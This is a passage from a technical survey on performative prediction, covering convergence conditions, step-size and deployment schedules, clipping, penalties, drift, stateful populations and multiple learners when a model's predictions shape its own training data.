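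Training loss is also a questionable measure in the image simulations, where each category's share of the next round was proportional to exp(−α × loss), with α equal to 20, 50 or 80. If one category's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its share is about 7 times smaller than the other's at α = 20 and about 3,000 times smaller at α = 80. A network can therefore lower its training loss by making the categories with high loss rarer.

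### Weakly convex losses

A κ-weakly convex loss can regain the guarantees for strongly convex losses if the operator adds a large enough penalty. Take (δ/2)‖θ‖² with δ > κ. The penalised loss is

ℓ(z;θ) + (δ/2)‖θ‖² = [ℓ(z;θ) + (κ/2)‖θ‖²] + ((δ − κ)/2)‖θ‖².

The part in brackets is convex by the definition of weak convexity, and the last term has curvature δ − κ. The sum is therefore strongly convex with γ = δ − κ. The penalty's gradient, δθ, doesn't involve the data, so the rate β at which the gradient changes with the data stays the same. The weak-feedback condition ρ < 1 becomes

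εβ < δ − κ,

so the penalty must exceed κ + εβ. If the loss is also smooth in the parameters, small gradient steps then converge to the unique stable model of the penalised loss.

For the squared error of a predicted probability, (y − σ(θ·x))², κ is about 0.12 when the feature vector x has length at most 1. It grows with the square of that length, so it is about 1.1 for feature vectors of length 3. If deployment changes only the outcomes, β is at most ½ for feature vectors of length 1. With ε = 0.2, the operator then needs δ above κ + βε = 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22.

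Even that penalty distorts the model considerably. For example, if a one-parameter model has x = 1 and the event happens 90% of the time whatever the model predicts, the model settles on a forecast of 64% when δ = 0.22.

The penalty can also determine where the loop ends up. In Farina and Perdomo's counterexample, κ = 2, β = 2 and ε = 1, so the condition requires δ > 4. The gradient from the data is always zero in this example, so the penalty alone moves the model to 0. The loop settles completely, but this model has a gap of 1, the worst possible, on the original loss.

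Centring the penalty on the middle of the permitted set Θ limits the error it adds. Let c be that middle point and r the largest distance from c to a permitted model. Adding (κ/2)‖θ − c‖² makes the loss convex, so the theorem for convex losses applies under feedback of any strength. Gradient retraining on the penalised loss then gives a mixture whose gap, measured with the penalty, tends to zero. Without the penalty, the gap is at most κr²/2 larger. In the counterexample, κ = 2 and r = ½, so the bound tends to ¼, and no mixture has a smaller gap. The guarantee is useful only when κr² is small. When the loss is the predicted probability and features have length 1, the bound tends to 0.06 if r = 1 and to 0.96 if r = 4, which is nearly useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

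This argument doesn't require a smooth loss, so it also covers weakly convex losses with kinks, such as |θ² − 1|. The theorems on single stationary models exclude these losses because Li and Wai, like Xie and colleagues, assume smoothness. For a fixed data distribution, Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that gradient-type steps still approach stationarity as measured by the Moreau envelope. The envelope at θ is the minimum, over all points, of the loss plus a quadratic penalty for distance from θ, which smooths out the kinks. A shift in the data changes the envelope by no more than it can change the loss. This suggests that Li and Wai's analysis would carry over to the envelope, with a residual proportional to λ times the gradient bound G, but their theorem does not include this case.

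### Neural networks

Another approach uses the fact that common losses are convex in the *prediction* even when they are nonconvex in the parameters. Squared error, for instance, has curvature 1 in the prediction for every network. Mofakhami and colleagues use this convexity to derive the condition √(Cε)·M/γ < 1.

The corrected version of their theorem has two parts. Convergence to a unique stable set of predictions requires a convex class of models, meaning that averaging any two models' predictions gives the predictions of a model in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class, since averaging the predictions of two small networks can give predictions that no network of that size produces. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. If 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, exact retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the ideal stable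 predictor. The size of this neighbourhood is proportional to the network's error in approximating the best predictor for each dataset, so larger networks can get closer.

One experiment tested exact retraining in a simulation of loan applicants. A network with six hidden units gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 − q, and the bank rejects the applicant with probability equal to the score plus q. A rejected applicant replaces the features that are easy to change, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant chosen at random. The condition for convex classes holds when q is above ½, and the stricter condition for ordinary networks holds when q is above ⅔.

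Retraining converged at q = 0.7 and q = 0.9, as the theory predicts. At q = 0.9, the bank rejects at least 90% of applicants whatever the network predicts, so scores can change the probability of rejection by at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee therefore covers the cases in which the network has the least influence on its data.

Khorsandi and colleagues weakened the condition to √ε·M/γ < 1 by measuring changes in predictions on the deployed model's own data instead of the original population's. They showed that this limit is exact for retraining on the latest data alone, since retraining fails to converge on some problems above it. Training on an equal mix of the two latest datasets raises the limit to about 1.155, provided that deployment changes the mix of people only slightly. In the same loan simulation, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after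 each deployment, especially in early rounds, and adding older datasets gave diminishing returns.

None of these theorems covers a network that learns by a few gradient steps per deployment. They assume that each round finds the best network for the current data, and that the class of networks is convex or nearly contains the ideal predictor. Gradient descent may instead stop at a local minimum, possibly a different one each round. Mofakhami and colleagues approximated exact retraining by running gradient descent until the loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹ between steps. This is a form of lazy deployment with very many steps, and it settled, which is encouraging evidence for operators who train to convergence between deployments.

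Li and Wai's theorem applies directly to operators who take only a few gradient steps, but its smoothness assumption is hard for neural networks to meet. In a network with several layers, the gradient can change faster as the weights grow, so the assumption holds only while the weights stay bounded. ReLU networks violate it because the ReLU function has a kink. The convolutional networks that Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are closer to what operators use, but the evidence from them consists of single runs in which a formula generated the feedback.

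## Choosing the step size, the penalty and the deployment schedule

Each guarantee so far comes with its own step sizes, batch sizes and deployment schedule. An operator has to choose these before the loop has run long enough for them to measure how strong the feedback is. The best choice depends mostly on how many deployments the operator can make, how much data each one yields, and whether the feedback is self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

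### Constant or shrinking steps

With a constant step size, the model approaches the stable model quickly and then keeps fluctuating around it, because every batch is a random sample. In the scalar example, if the mean of a batch has sampling variance σ², the variance of the forecast around its stable value settles at

ησ² / [(1 − b)(2 − η(1 − b))].

Hardt proves an upper bound of the same form for linear models with squared loss. If σ is 10 and η is 0.2, the rainy-commute forecast (b = −0.5) fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2.8 minutes, and the watch-time forecast (b = 0.6) with one of 5.1 seconds. Self-fulfilling feedback raises this noise floor because it weakens the correction of each random error. Averaging 100 times as many outcomes per step lowers the floor tenfold. Cutting η to 0.02 lowers it only about threefold and makes retraining settle about ten times more slowly.

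Drusvyatskiy and Xiao saw the same pattern in their simulation of two forecasts that affect each other's outcomes. With η fixed at 0.01, the squared distance to the stable model fell geometrically and then levelled off at a value that depended on both η and ρ.

Shrinking the steps over time can remove the error floor. Hardt proves that the error tends to zero if the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with steps proportional to 1/t. If the steps shrink too fast, however, convergence can be very slow. The usual schedule for a strongly convex loss with curvature 1 is η = 1/t, but this ignores the feedback, which reduces the effective curvature to 0.4 in the watch-time example. If the forecast starts at 20 seconds, 30 seconds below its stable value, and sampling noise is negligible, it is still 4.8 seconds off after 36 deployments and 0.5 seconds off after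 10,000.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the effective curvature γ − εβ instead. Their step size for the k-th deployment is

η_k = 1 / [(γ − εβ)k + 8L²/(γ − εβ)],

where L limits how fast the gradients grow with distance from the best model. The second term keeps the early steps short. In the watch-time example the error would be 17 seconds after 36 deployments, worse than with 1/t, but only 0.15 seconds after 10,000. A constant step of 0.5 would leave 0.01 seconds after 36 deployments, plus the noise floor. If watch times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds and the platform records 10,000 views per deployment, that floor is about 0.5 seconds. An operator with few deployments and plenty of data should therefore prefer constant steps, and perhaps shrink them once successive updates stop pointing in a consistent direction.

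For merely convex losses, a constant step also gives a better guarantee when the number of deployments T is known in advance. With η = R/(G√T), Zinkevich's argument bounds the stability gap of the mixture by GR/√T, a third less than with the decreasing steps R/(G√t). If G = 1, R = 2 and T = 36, the constant step is η = 0.33 and the gap is at most 0.33, compared with a bound of 0.5 for the decreasing steps.

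### Gradient clipping

Many pipelines clip gradients by shortening any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold c to length c. This reduces the influence of outliers on the model. Clipping is also a standard part of differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person's data from the model.

Clipping changes where the loop settles, and feedback makes the change larger. *Clipped SGD Algorithms for Performative Prediction* (Li, Yemini and Wai, 2024) simulates a case equivalent to this one. One outcome in ten is 10 and the rest are 0, and the forecast θ then shifts every outcome by bθ. The mean is 1 + bθ, so the stable forecast is 1/(1 − b). With a clipping threshold of 1, the one high outcome can pull the forecast up only with strength 1, while each of the nine low ones pulls it down with strength (1 − b)θ. These balance at θ = 1/[9(1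 − b)]. With b = 0.1, the clipped loop settles at 0.12 instead of 1.11. With b = 0.5, it settles at 0.22 instead of 2, and the error grows from 0.99 to 1.78.

No step size removes this error. For strongly convex losses under weak feedback, Li and colleagues bound the squared distance that remains after any number of deployments by

8(G − c)² / (γ − εβ)²

when c is below the largest gradient length G. They also construct, for every such c, a problem in which the remaining squared distance really does grow like 1/(γ − εβ)². Clipping does no harm if the threshold is above G, but then it does nothing.

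In squared-error regression, clipping each example's gradient is the same as training on the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The Huber loss is convex, so the guarantee for stable mixtures still holds, but for the Huber loss rather than squared error. Clipping may be acceptable if the outliers are recording errors, but it is a poor choice if rare large outcomes matter most.

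Li and colleagues adapted DiceSGD to retraining under feedback. The algorithm keeps a running total of everything that clipping has removed and adds a clipped portion of it back at each step. The loop can settle only when this total stops changing. If the threshold for clipping the total is at least as high as the one for the gradients, the full average gradient must then be zero. They prove that the squared distance to the stable model shrinks like 1/t under weak feedback if the running total stays bounded, which they checked only in simulations. On a credit dataset of 15,776 people who reacted to a simulated bank, DiceSGD kept improving while ordinary clipping levelled off.

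DiceSGD is less attractive for private training, because in these simulations it needed noise with about ten times the standard deviation to give the same privacy as ordinary clipping. With ordinary clipping, the noise must grow in proportion to the threshold c and to the square root of the number of updates, so a higher threshold reduces clipping error but adds noise.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved convergence for a different clipped-gradient method, which shortens a step only when the linear estimate of the loss would otherwise fall below zero. This shortening does not change the stable model.

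### Greedy and lazy deployment

Lazy deployment takes n(k) gradient steps on data from the k-th deployed model before releasing the next one, while greedy deployment takes one step. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that both reach the stable model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and ρ is below 1.

For greedy deployment with the step sizes above, the expected squared distance to the stable model after k deployments is at most M/[(γ − εβ)²k + 8L²], where M depends on the noise and the starting distance. This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, with γ − εβ in place of γ.

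Lazy deployment approximates exact retraining, because many steps on data from one model bring the parameters close to the best model for those data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let the number of steps per deployment grow like k^α, where k counts deployments and the operator chooses α. In squared distance, the error from the starting point then shrinks by a factor of roughly ρ² per deployment, and the error from noise shrinks roughly like 1/k^α. The table shows what their bounds imply for a squared distance of 0.0001, ignoring constants.

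| Schedule | Deployments | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

The last row is optimistic unless the feedback is weak. At ρ = 0.9, even ten rounds of exact retraining can leave 35% of the starting distance. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao improved on this trade-off by modifying the standard algorithms so that the number of deployments grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, while the number of examples stays about the same as for greedy deployment.

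Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also compared the schedules in simulations, repeating each run 30 times. In the first simulation, the outcome was normally distributed with mean 10 + εθ and standard deviation 0.1, and the forecast started at 10. With the same number of examples, greedy deployment came closer to the stable forecast when ε was small, and lazy deployment came closer when ε was near 1. They then varied α with ε set to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Slowly growing schedules made faster progress at first, but quickly growing ones did better in the long run and needed far fewer deployments. In each run of 50,000 gradient steps, greedy deployment releases 50,000 models, compared with about 316 for lazy deployment with α = 1 and about 53 with α = 2.

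The second simulation modeled credit scoring, where the guarantees require ε to be below about 0.01. Greedy deployment did better with ε = 0.001, but lazy deployment did clearly better with ε = 100 and improved further as α increased. The theory is far from covering ε = 100, which puts ρ in the thousands. In this simulation, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also gave both methods much larger steps than their theorems recommend, using a multiplier they found by experiment.

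Strong feedback does not always call for lazy deployment. Lazy deployment follows the behaviour of exact retraining, which settles in both simulations and was used to locate the stable model in the second. Where exact retraining diverges, a lazy schedule whose gaps between deployments grow without limit diverges too.

In the scalar example with large batches, n steps of size η move the forecast a fraction w = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ of the way to the latest observed mean. Lazy deployment is therefore equivalent to a single gradient step of size w, and it settles when w is below 2/(1 − b). With b = −2 and η = 0.2, four steps per deployment multiply the error by −0.77, so the loop settles, and five steps multiply it by −1.02, so it diverges. With b = 0.9 and the same η, more steps speed up convergence. It takes 114 deployments to reduce the error to a tenth with one step per deployment, and 22 with unlimited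 steps.

An operator should therefore check whether the feedback is self-fulfilling or self-defeating before lengthening the interval between deployments. Many gradient steps between deployments work better when the feedback is self-fulfilling with b below 1, but strong self-defeating feedback requires few or small steps.

### When deployments are the bottleneck

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient steps of size R/(G√t) with G = 1 and R = 2 are guaranteed to bring the mixture's gap down to 0.01 only after 90,000 deployments. At 36 deployments a year, that would take 2,500 years. Strong convexity with γ = 1 reduces the number to about 340, or about nine and a half years.

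Farina and Perdomo designed a procedure that needs far fewer deployments when the model has few parameters. It assumes nothing about how the data respond and works by repeatedly cutting a search region.

1. The operator starts with a box in parameter space that contains every permitted model and proposes a point near its centre. If the point is not a permitted model, the operator cuts it off and proposes another without deploying anything.
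2. The operator deploys the proposed model, collects a large batch and computes the average gradient.
3. The operator discards the part of the region that lies in the direction of the gradient, where a linear estimate predicts a higher loss on those data, and proposes a new point near the centre of what is left.
4. When the region is small enough, the operator stops deploying and uses the recorded gradients to compute a probability for each deployed model.

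In ordinary convex optimisation, the cuts shrink the region around the best model. Under feedback there may be no stable model, so the cuts are used to rule out any alternative that beats every deployed model by more than the target gap, judged by the recorded gradients. They have done this once the remaining region is too small to contain a ball of a certain radius. The minimax theorem then guarantees that the deployed models can be weighted so that no alternative beats them on average by more than this gap. These weights can be computed from stored data.

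With one parameter, the procedure repeatedly halves the search region. In the earlier cutoff example, the outcome is 1 for forecasts up to ½ and 0 above it. Deploying ½ produces an outcome of 1, so the operator keeps the upper half of the range. The next forecasts are 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and each produces an outcome of 0, so the region shrinks towards ½ from above. The tenth forecast is 0.501. If the operator then chooses between 0.501 and ½ with nearly equal probability, the gap is about 0.0005. Pooled retraining took 10,000 deployments to get about as close.

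For d parameters, the number of deployments grows like d·log(1/gap), with further logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo prove that this is nearly the best possible. They build a distribution map for which deploying a model reveals the value and slope of a hidden convex function at that point, and they show that the average of any stable mixture nearly minimises the function. Known limits on how fast any method can minimise such functions therefore also limit how few deployments are enough. When the gap is below a constant divided by d, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, on the order of the smaller of d·log(1/gap) and 1/gap² deployments. Collecting more data per deployment does not reduce this number, because each deployment in their construction produces a single, certain outcome.

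The procedure needs large batches because an inaccurate gradient can make it cut away the wrong part of the region. The table compares the methods for a gap of 0.01 and ten parameters, with G = 1, R = 2 and, where the loss is strongly convex, γ = 1. The batch sizes use the constants in Farina and Perdomo's proof, with 95% confidence and about 100 deployments.

| Method | Loss | Deployments | Examples per deployment |
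|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Merely convex | 90,000 | 1 |
| Gradient steps | Strongly convex | 340 | 1 |
| Cutting planes | Merely convex | About 70 times an unstated constant | 24 million |
| Cutting planes | Strongly convex | About 70 times an unstated constant | 10,000 |

The gradient bounds hold on average over the random data, so a single run with one example per deployment could do worse. The batch of 24 million examples is more than most platforms could collect between deployments. Accepting a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.01 reduces the batch to about 2.7 million.

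The number of parameters, d, matters just as much. The gradient bound does not depend on d, so for a merely convex model with more than several thousand parameters, gradient steps need fewer deployments than cutting planes if the unstated constant is near 1. Cutting planes suit small models, such as a scorecard with ten or twenty weights.

The early proposals lie near the middle of the permitted range, however well the existing model works, and real users receive their predictions. The guarantee doesn't measure the harm this can do. A cautious operator could first shrink the permitted range around the current model, but the gap would then compare the mixture only with models inside the smaller range. Farina and Perdomo's paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how the procedure would perform on a real platform.

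### Penalties under strong self-fulfilling feedback

When the feedback b is 1 or more, no positive step size makes the scalar loop settle, and a penalty or a rescaling of the model is needed. In Hardt's watch-time model, suppose that deploying predictions f(x) produces an average watch time of 0.1s(x) + 3f(x), where s(x) is the quality of video x and b = 3. Exact retraining then triples every deviation from the stable model at each round.

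Hardt adds a penalty δf(x)² to the squared error. Each round of exact retraining now gives

f_{t+1}(x) = [0.1s(x) + 3f_t(x)] / (1 + δ).

The loop settles if 1 + δ is larger than 3. With δ = 6, each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 3/7, and the predictions converge to 0.1s(x)/(7 − 3) = 0.025s(x). The penalty also makes gradient retraining converge. In the scalar version, each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 + δ − b), or 1 − 4η here, so any step size below 0.5 works.

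Hardt's results partly address the earlier warning from Anagnostides and colleagues that a penalty can eliminate the stable models worth finding. The penalty changes the scale of the signal but not its direction, so the limit 0.025s(x) still ranks the videos exactly by quality. The operator can recover the scale by estimating b from two successive updates and multiplying the limit by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b), which gives the stable model of the original loss.

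Both points hold, but the recovered model is not always worth deploying, as the example shows. The multiplier is 4/(−2) = −2, so the stable model of the original loss is −0.05s(x), which ranks the videos in reverse order of quality. It is self-consistent, since deploying it produces an average of 0.1s(x) − 0.15s(x) = −0.05s(x). Here the penalty has eliminated a stable model that would serve viewers very badly and that exact retraining would move away from after the slightest error.

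When b is below 1, the multiplier is positive and the recovered model is sensible. Small gradient steps then settle on that model by themselves, so the penalty is often unnecessary.

The penalised model is useful for ranking, but its forecasts are misleading. Deploying 0.025s(x) produces an average outcome of 0.175s(x), so every prediction is too low by a factor of seven, which makes the model unsuitable for a service that publishes travel times.

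The ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose video A has a signal part of 0.10 and feedback of 1, and video B has a signal part of 0.08 and feedback of 3. With δ = 6, the predictions converge to 0.10/6 ≈ 0.017 for A and 0.08/4 = 0.020 for B, so B ranks first despite its weaker signal. Hardt notes that under uneven feedback the stable model need not point in the direction of the signal.

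Operators should also check which penalty their software applies. Hardt penalises squared predictions, whereas the usual ridge penalty applies to squared parameters. The two agree when the features are uncorrelated and have the same average square. Otherwise, the ridge penalty shrinks some directions more than others, which can change the ranking.

### Rescaling after each round

When only the ranking matters, the operator can instead rescale the fitted model to a fixed size before each deployment. The feedback then acts on a prediction of constant size, so it cannot escalate. Hardt proves that exact retraining with this rescaling converges to the direction of the signal under self-fulfilling feedback of any strength, unless it starts exactly opposite to the signal. If the signal has strength α and φ is the angle between the deployed model and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by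 at most b/(α + b).

Convergence is slow when feedback is strong and the signal is weak. For b = 3 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.968, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal takes about 92 rounds to come within 6 degrees of it. With the penalty δ = 6, a model of the same initial size takes 8 rounds.

The penalty is faster than rescaling but more sensitive to sampling noise. It shrinks the whole model to 0.025 times the signal, and a sampling error of a given size changes the direction of a small model more than that of a large one. In this example, the same noise changes the penalised model's direction about five times as much as the rescaled model's. Rescaling is therefore better for an operator with small batches and frequent deployments, and the penalty is better with large batches and few deployments.

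### The model to ship

At the end of a run, the operator can use the latest model, the average of the deployed models' parameters, or a random mixture of those models. The latest model is a safe choice for smooth, strongly convex losses when ρ is below 1. In the scalar example, it is also safe under stronger self-defeating feedback if the steps are small enough.

Averaging reduces the noise that constant steps leave. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao proved that, when ρ is below ½, any online algorithm with logarithmic regret produces an average model that nearly minimises the loss on the stable model's data. For mixtures with a small EVI gap, the stricter measure based on gradients, the average stays stable up to ρ = 1.

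Farina and Perdomo's proof compares two effects of collapsing a mixture into its mean. Replacing the mixture by one model changes the data, and this can raise the gap by at most an amount proportional to εβ. Strong convexity lowers the gap by an amount proportional to γ, multiplied by the same squared distances between models. The sum is

gap(mean) ≤ EVI gap of the mixture + ½(εβ − γ)·S,

where S adds the models' average squared distance from their mean to their average squared distance from the best replacement on the mean's data. When ρ ≤ 1, the last term is zero or negative and drops out.

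The bound also applies just above the threshold. Since S is at most 2R², the extra term is at most (εβ − γ)R². With γ = 1, R = 2 and ρ = 1.01, this adds at most 0.04 to the gap. At ρ = 1.5 the extra term can be as large as 2, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The bound also fails when there is no finite ε, as in the cutoff example, where the mean of a nearly stable mixture has a gap of about ¼.

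Operators who intend to average the output of the cutting-plane procedure need larger batches. For a strongly convex loss, the batch of 10,000 examples in the table guarantees a stability gap of 0.01 but only guarantees an EVI gap of about 0.17. Reducing the EVI gap to 0.01 requires a batch of 24 million.

If ρ is above 1 or the response jumps, the mixture is the only option with a general guarantee, but it is awkward to run. The operator has to maintain every model that has a positive probability, which means up to one model per deployment for the cutting-plane procedure and every past model for gradient retraining. If a school system drew a model separately for each student, as Farina and Perdomo imagine for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, two students with identical records could receive different labels, and the school would have to justify this to their parents.

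Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note two drawbacks of frequent switching: putting a new classifier into production is technically difficult, and users must adapt to it. Any single model drawn from a stable mixture can also fit the data it induces badly. An operator who cannot accept a poor fit on any given day should use a penalty, or weaken the influence of predictions on decisions until ρ is at most 1, and then deploy a single model.

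## Outside drift, past models, other learners and model-made data

In the simple loop, only one operator's current model changes the data. In practice, roadworks also change travel times, listeners remember last year's playlists, several apps forecast the same road, and language models train on text that earlier models generated. Each of these changes which loops settle, and some change how large a step is safe.

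### Outside drift

Lee and Zrnic combine model-driven and external change by splitting each round's data in two. A share 1 − αₜ responds to the deployed model, and the remaining share αₜ comes from a distribution Pₜ that the model cannot influence:

𝒟ₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)𝒟(θ) + αₜPₜ.

Both Pₜ and αₜ may change from round to round. Because only part of the data responds, a change in the model moves the mixture by at most (1 − αₜ)ε per unit. The weak-feedback condition ρ < 1 therefore relaxes to

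(1 − α_min)ρ < 1,

where α_min is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least 30% of the data always comes from outside, ρ can be as high as 1.43. In the scalar example, outside data can even rescue a loop that no step size would settle. With b = 2, forecasts run away, but if 60% of outcomes ignore the forecast, the effective feedback is 0.8. The outside data act like a penalty, except that they pull the model towards Pₜ instead of towards zero.

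What the loop settles on can now move. Each round has its own stable model, θₜ*, and Lee and Zrnic measure how much higher the performative risk of the deployed models is, in total, than that of these moving targets. For gradient retraining they use the step size of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues with (1 − αₜ)ε in place of ε. Each step then multiplies the distance to the current target by at most some factor q below 1, after which the target moves by Δₜ. If Dₜ is the distance in round t,

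Dₜ₊₁ ≤ qDₜ + Δₜ.

Adding this up over all rounds gives

D₁ + … + D_T ≤ (D₁ + total movement of the target)/(1 − q).

If the performative risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, the total excess risk is at most L times the right-hand side. Each movement of the target adds an error that later steps shrink geometrically, so each movement adds a fixed amount to the total. If the target stops moving, the total stays bounded however long the loop runs.

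Feedback also affects how far the target moves. Suppose a quarter of a video's views come from other websites, where the platform's forecast has no influence, and last p seconds on average. The other views still average 20 + 0.6θ seconds. The stable forecast is then (15 + 0.25p)/0.55, so it rises by 0.45 seconds for each extra second of p, although outside views are only 0.25 of the total. If p rises by one second per deployment, gradient retraining with η = 0.2 eventually trails the stable forecast by 4.1 seconds, and exact retraining trails it by 0.8 seconds.

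Larger steps reduce this lag but let in more sampling noise. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the squared tracking error for a constant step, up to a constant factor, by

(1 − γη)ᵗD₀² + ησ²/γ + (Δ/(γη))²,

where D₀ is the starting distance, σ² the gradient noise and Δ the typical movement of the target per round. The last two terms pull η in opposite directions, and they balance near η = (2Δ²/(γσ²))^(1/3), unless that exceeds the largest step the smoothness of the loss allows. Cutler and colleagues show that their guarantees carry over to data that also depend on the model, with almost no loss.

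In the watch-time loop with 10,000 views per deployment, a step of η = 0.5 left noise of about half a second. If the stable forecast moves by 0.1 seconds per deployment, the lag is also about half a second. With η = 0.05, the noise almost disappears but the forecast lags by 5 seconds. Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with larger steps and reducing them towards the value that balances noise against lag, which reaches the same error sooner than using that value throughout.

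Shrinking the step size to zero is a mistake under lasting drift. Without feedback, a forecast updated with steps of 1/t is a running average, so it trails steadily rising outcomes by about half of their total rise. This lag probably explains the weakest of Lee and Zrnic's results, a bound on the average excess risk of greedy deployment with steps proportional to 1/t. The bound tends to zero only if the target's movement shrinks faster than 1/t. They leave open whether a better analysis would remove this restriction. In the scalar example it would not, because the lag never closes when the target's movement shrinks exactly like 1/t. Lazy deployment avoids the problem by restarting its step sizes after each deployment. Its bound again depends on the target's total movement, plus a sampling error.

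Seasonal change is easier to handle than irregular change. Hardt proves that if the environment and the feedback repeat with a fixed period, and the size of the feedback stays uniformly below 1, exact retraining approaches the same repeating cycle from any starting point. A travel-time service would end up with a summer model and a winter model, each lagging somewhat behind the season.

Lee and Zrnic tested their bounds on simulated credit applicants, using 16 features from a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders. Some applicants adapted to the model, as in the earlier credit simulations, while an outside group did not respond to it. When the outside group's average features jumped at random every round, excess risk was lower when that group's share of the data fell faster. When those averages stayed fixed, excess risk was lower when the share fell more slowly, and lowest in the runs with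 only outside data. Both results agree with the theory, but the simulation drew both groups from normal distributions and used artificial drift, so it doesn't show how much real credit data drift.

### Data that remember past models

The distribution map 𝒟(θ) assumes that people respond fully and at once to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, under which the new distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model:

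dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The map is ε-jointly sensitive if changing the old distribution and the model changes the new distribution by at most ε times the sum of those two changes. If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps the same model deployed, the data approach a single distribution. The loop can settle at a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the model leaves the distribution unchanged and has the lowest loss on it.

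Brown and colleagues prove that exact retraining converges to a unique stable pair when

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

This is stricter than the memoryless condition εβ/γ < 1, and their example shows that it needs to be. The loss is (y − θ)², for which β = γ, and the outcome follows yₜ = 1 + εyₜ₋₁ + εθₜ. Exact retraining sets each forecast to the last outcome, so θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2εθₜ. With ε = 0.6, the memoryless condition holds because εβ/γ = 0.6, but each change in the forecast is 1.2 times the previous one, so retraining diverges.

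This is because one round captures only part of the response. If the operator kept θ in place, the outcome would eventually reach (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), which rises by 1.5 for each unit of θ when ε = 0.6. In general, the long-run sensitivity is at most ε/(1 − ε). Replacing ε with this bound in the old condition ρ < 1 gives exactly the condition of Brown and colleagues. An operator who measures feedback from the first data after a deployment can therefore get a number low enough to suggest that retraining will settle when it will actually diverge. To measure the full response, the operator has to keep the test model in place until outcomes stop changing.

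Brown and colleagues prove their results for exact retraining, but the scalar example shows what to expect from gradient steps. If the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its full response each round, gradient descent with small enough steps still settles whenever the long-run b is below 1. A pure delay can require smaller steps. With b = −2, the limit on η falls from 0.67 to 0.5 if everyone reacts one round late.

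When people learn about a new model at different speeds, the operator can retrain every round or wait until everyone has caught up. Brown and colleagues study k groups of equal size, in which the first group reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Both policies converge under the memoryless condition εβ/γ < 1. In their simulation, three copies of Perdomo and colleagues' credit applicants responded to the bank's model at these speeds. Waiting needed fewer retraining runs at the two weaker strengths of feedback, but retraining every round always settled in fewer rounds. Waiting is better for an operator whose training is expensive and who can tolerate delay.

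Groups that responded slowly received fewer favourable predictions before the loop settled. Over the first ten rounds, at the middle strength of feedback, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited before retraining. The difference disappeared once the slower groups caught up. Accuracy was high long before the parameters stopped moving, so an operator watching only accuracy would have missed the remaining disadvantage.

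Past models can also affect later data by changing who remains in it. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a population of several groups whose shares change with the model's accuracy on each group. This feedback can drive a group out. Suppose two groups have outcomes 0 and 10, and the model forecasts the overall average for everyone. If the second group makes up 60% of users, the forecast is 6, which is closer to that group's outcome. If accuracy attracts users, the second group's share grows and the forecast rises. Eventually only the second group is left, and the forecast of 10 is correct for everyone in it.

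Farina and Perdomo let the distribution in round t depend in any way on all models deployed so far, which also covers Lee and Zrnic's outside drift. The regret proof still holds unchanged, so the average loss of the deployed sequence exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most Regret_T/T. They call a sequence for which this excess vanishes a *stable sequence*.

A stable sequence is a weaker result than a stable mixture in two respects. First, an operator can deploy a stable mixture again and, without memory, get the same data on average. A stable sequence can't be reused this way because its data depended on the order of the models and on everything that happened before. Second, the comparison with one fixed model is too easy to pass when the world drifts. If trips get a minute longer every month for 100 months, the best fixed forecast is wrong by 25 minutes on average, so a service whose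 forecasts always trail by 20 minutes beats it and counts as stable. Under lasting drift, Lee and Zrnic's comparison with a moving target is more informative but needs their stronger assumptions.

### Several learners

Several models can affect the same data, as when navigation companies forecast the same roads or universities screen applicants who tailor one application to several of them. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies this setting with n operators. Each has its own loss and its own data, and that data depends on all n models. In a stable equilibrium, each operator's model has the lowest loss on the data that the full set of models produces for that operator.

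When each operator's loss depends only on its own model, they prove that a unique stable equilibrium exists and that exact retraining finds it if

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1,

where ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ is operator i's feedback ratio and εᵢ measures how far its data move per unit change in all the models taken together. If every operator has a ratio of 0.4, six operators satisfy the condition and seven do not.

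Farina and Perdomo point out that the condition becomes harder to meet as n grows. Whether this happens in a given market depends on whether new learners add influence or only share the existing influence. Suppose the mean trip time is a + b times the average of n apps' forecasts. Each app's ratio is then |b|/√n, and the joint condition is |b| < 1 for any number of apps. If the mean is instead a + b times the sum of the forecasts, each app adds its own effect and the condition is n|b| < 1.

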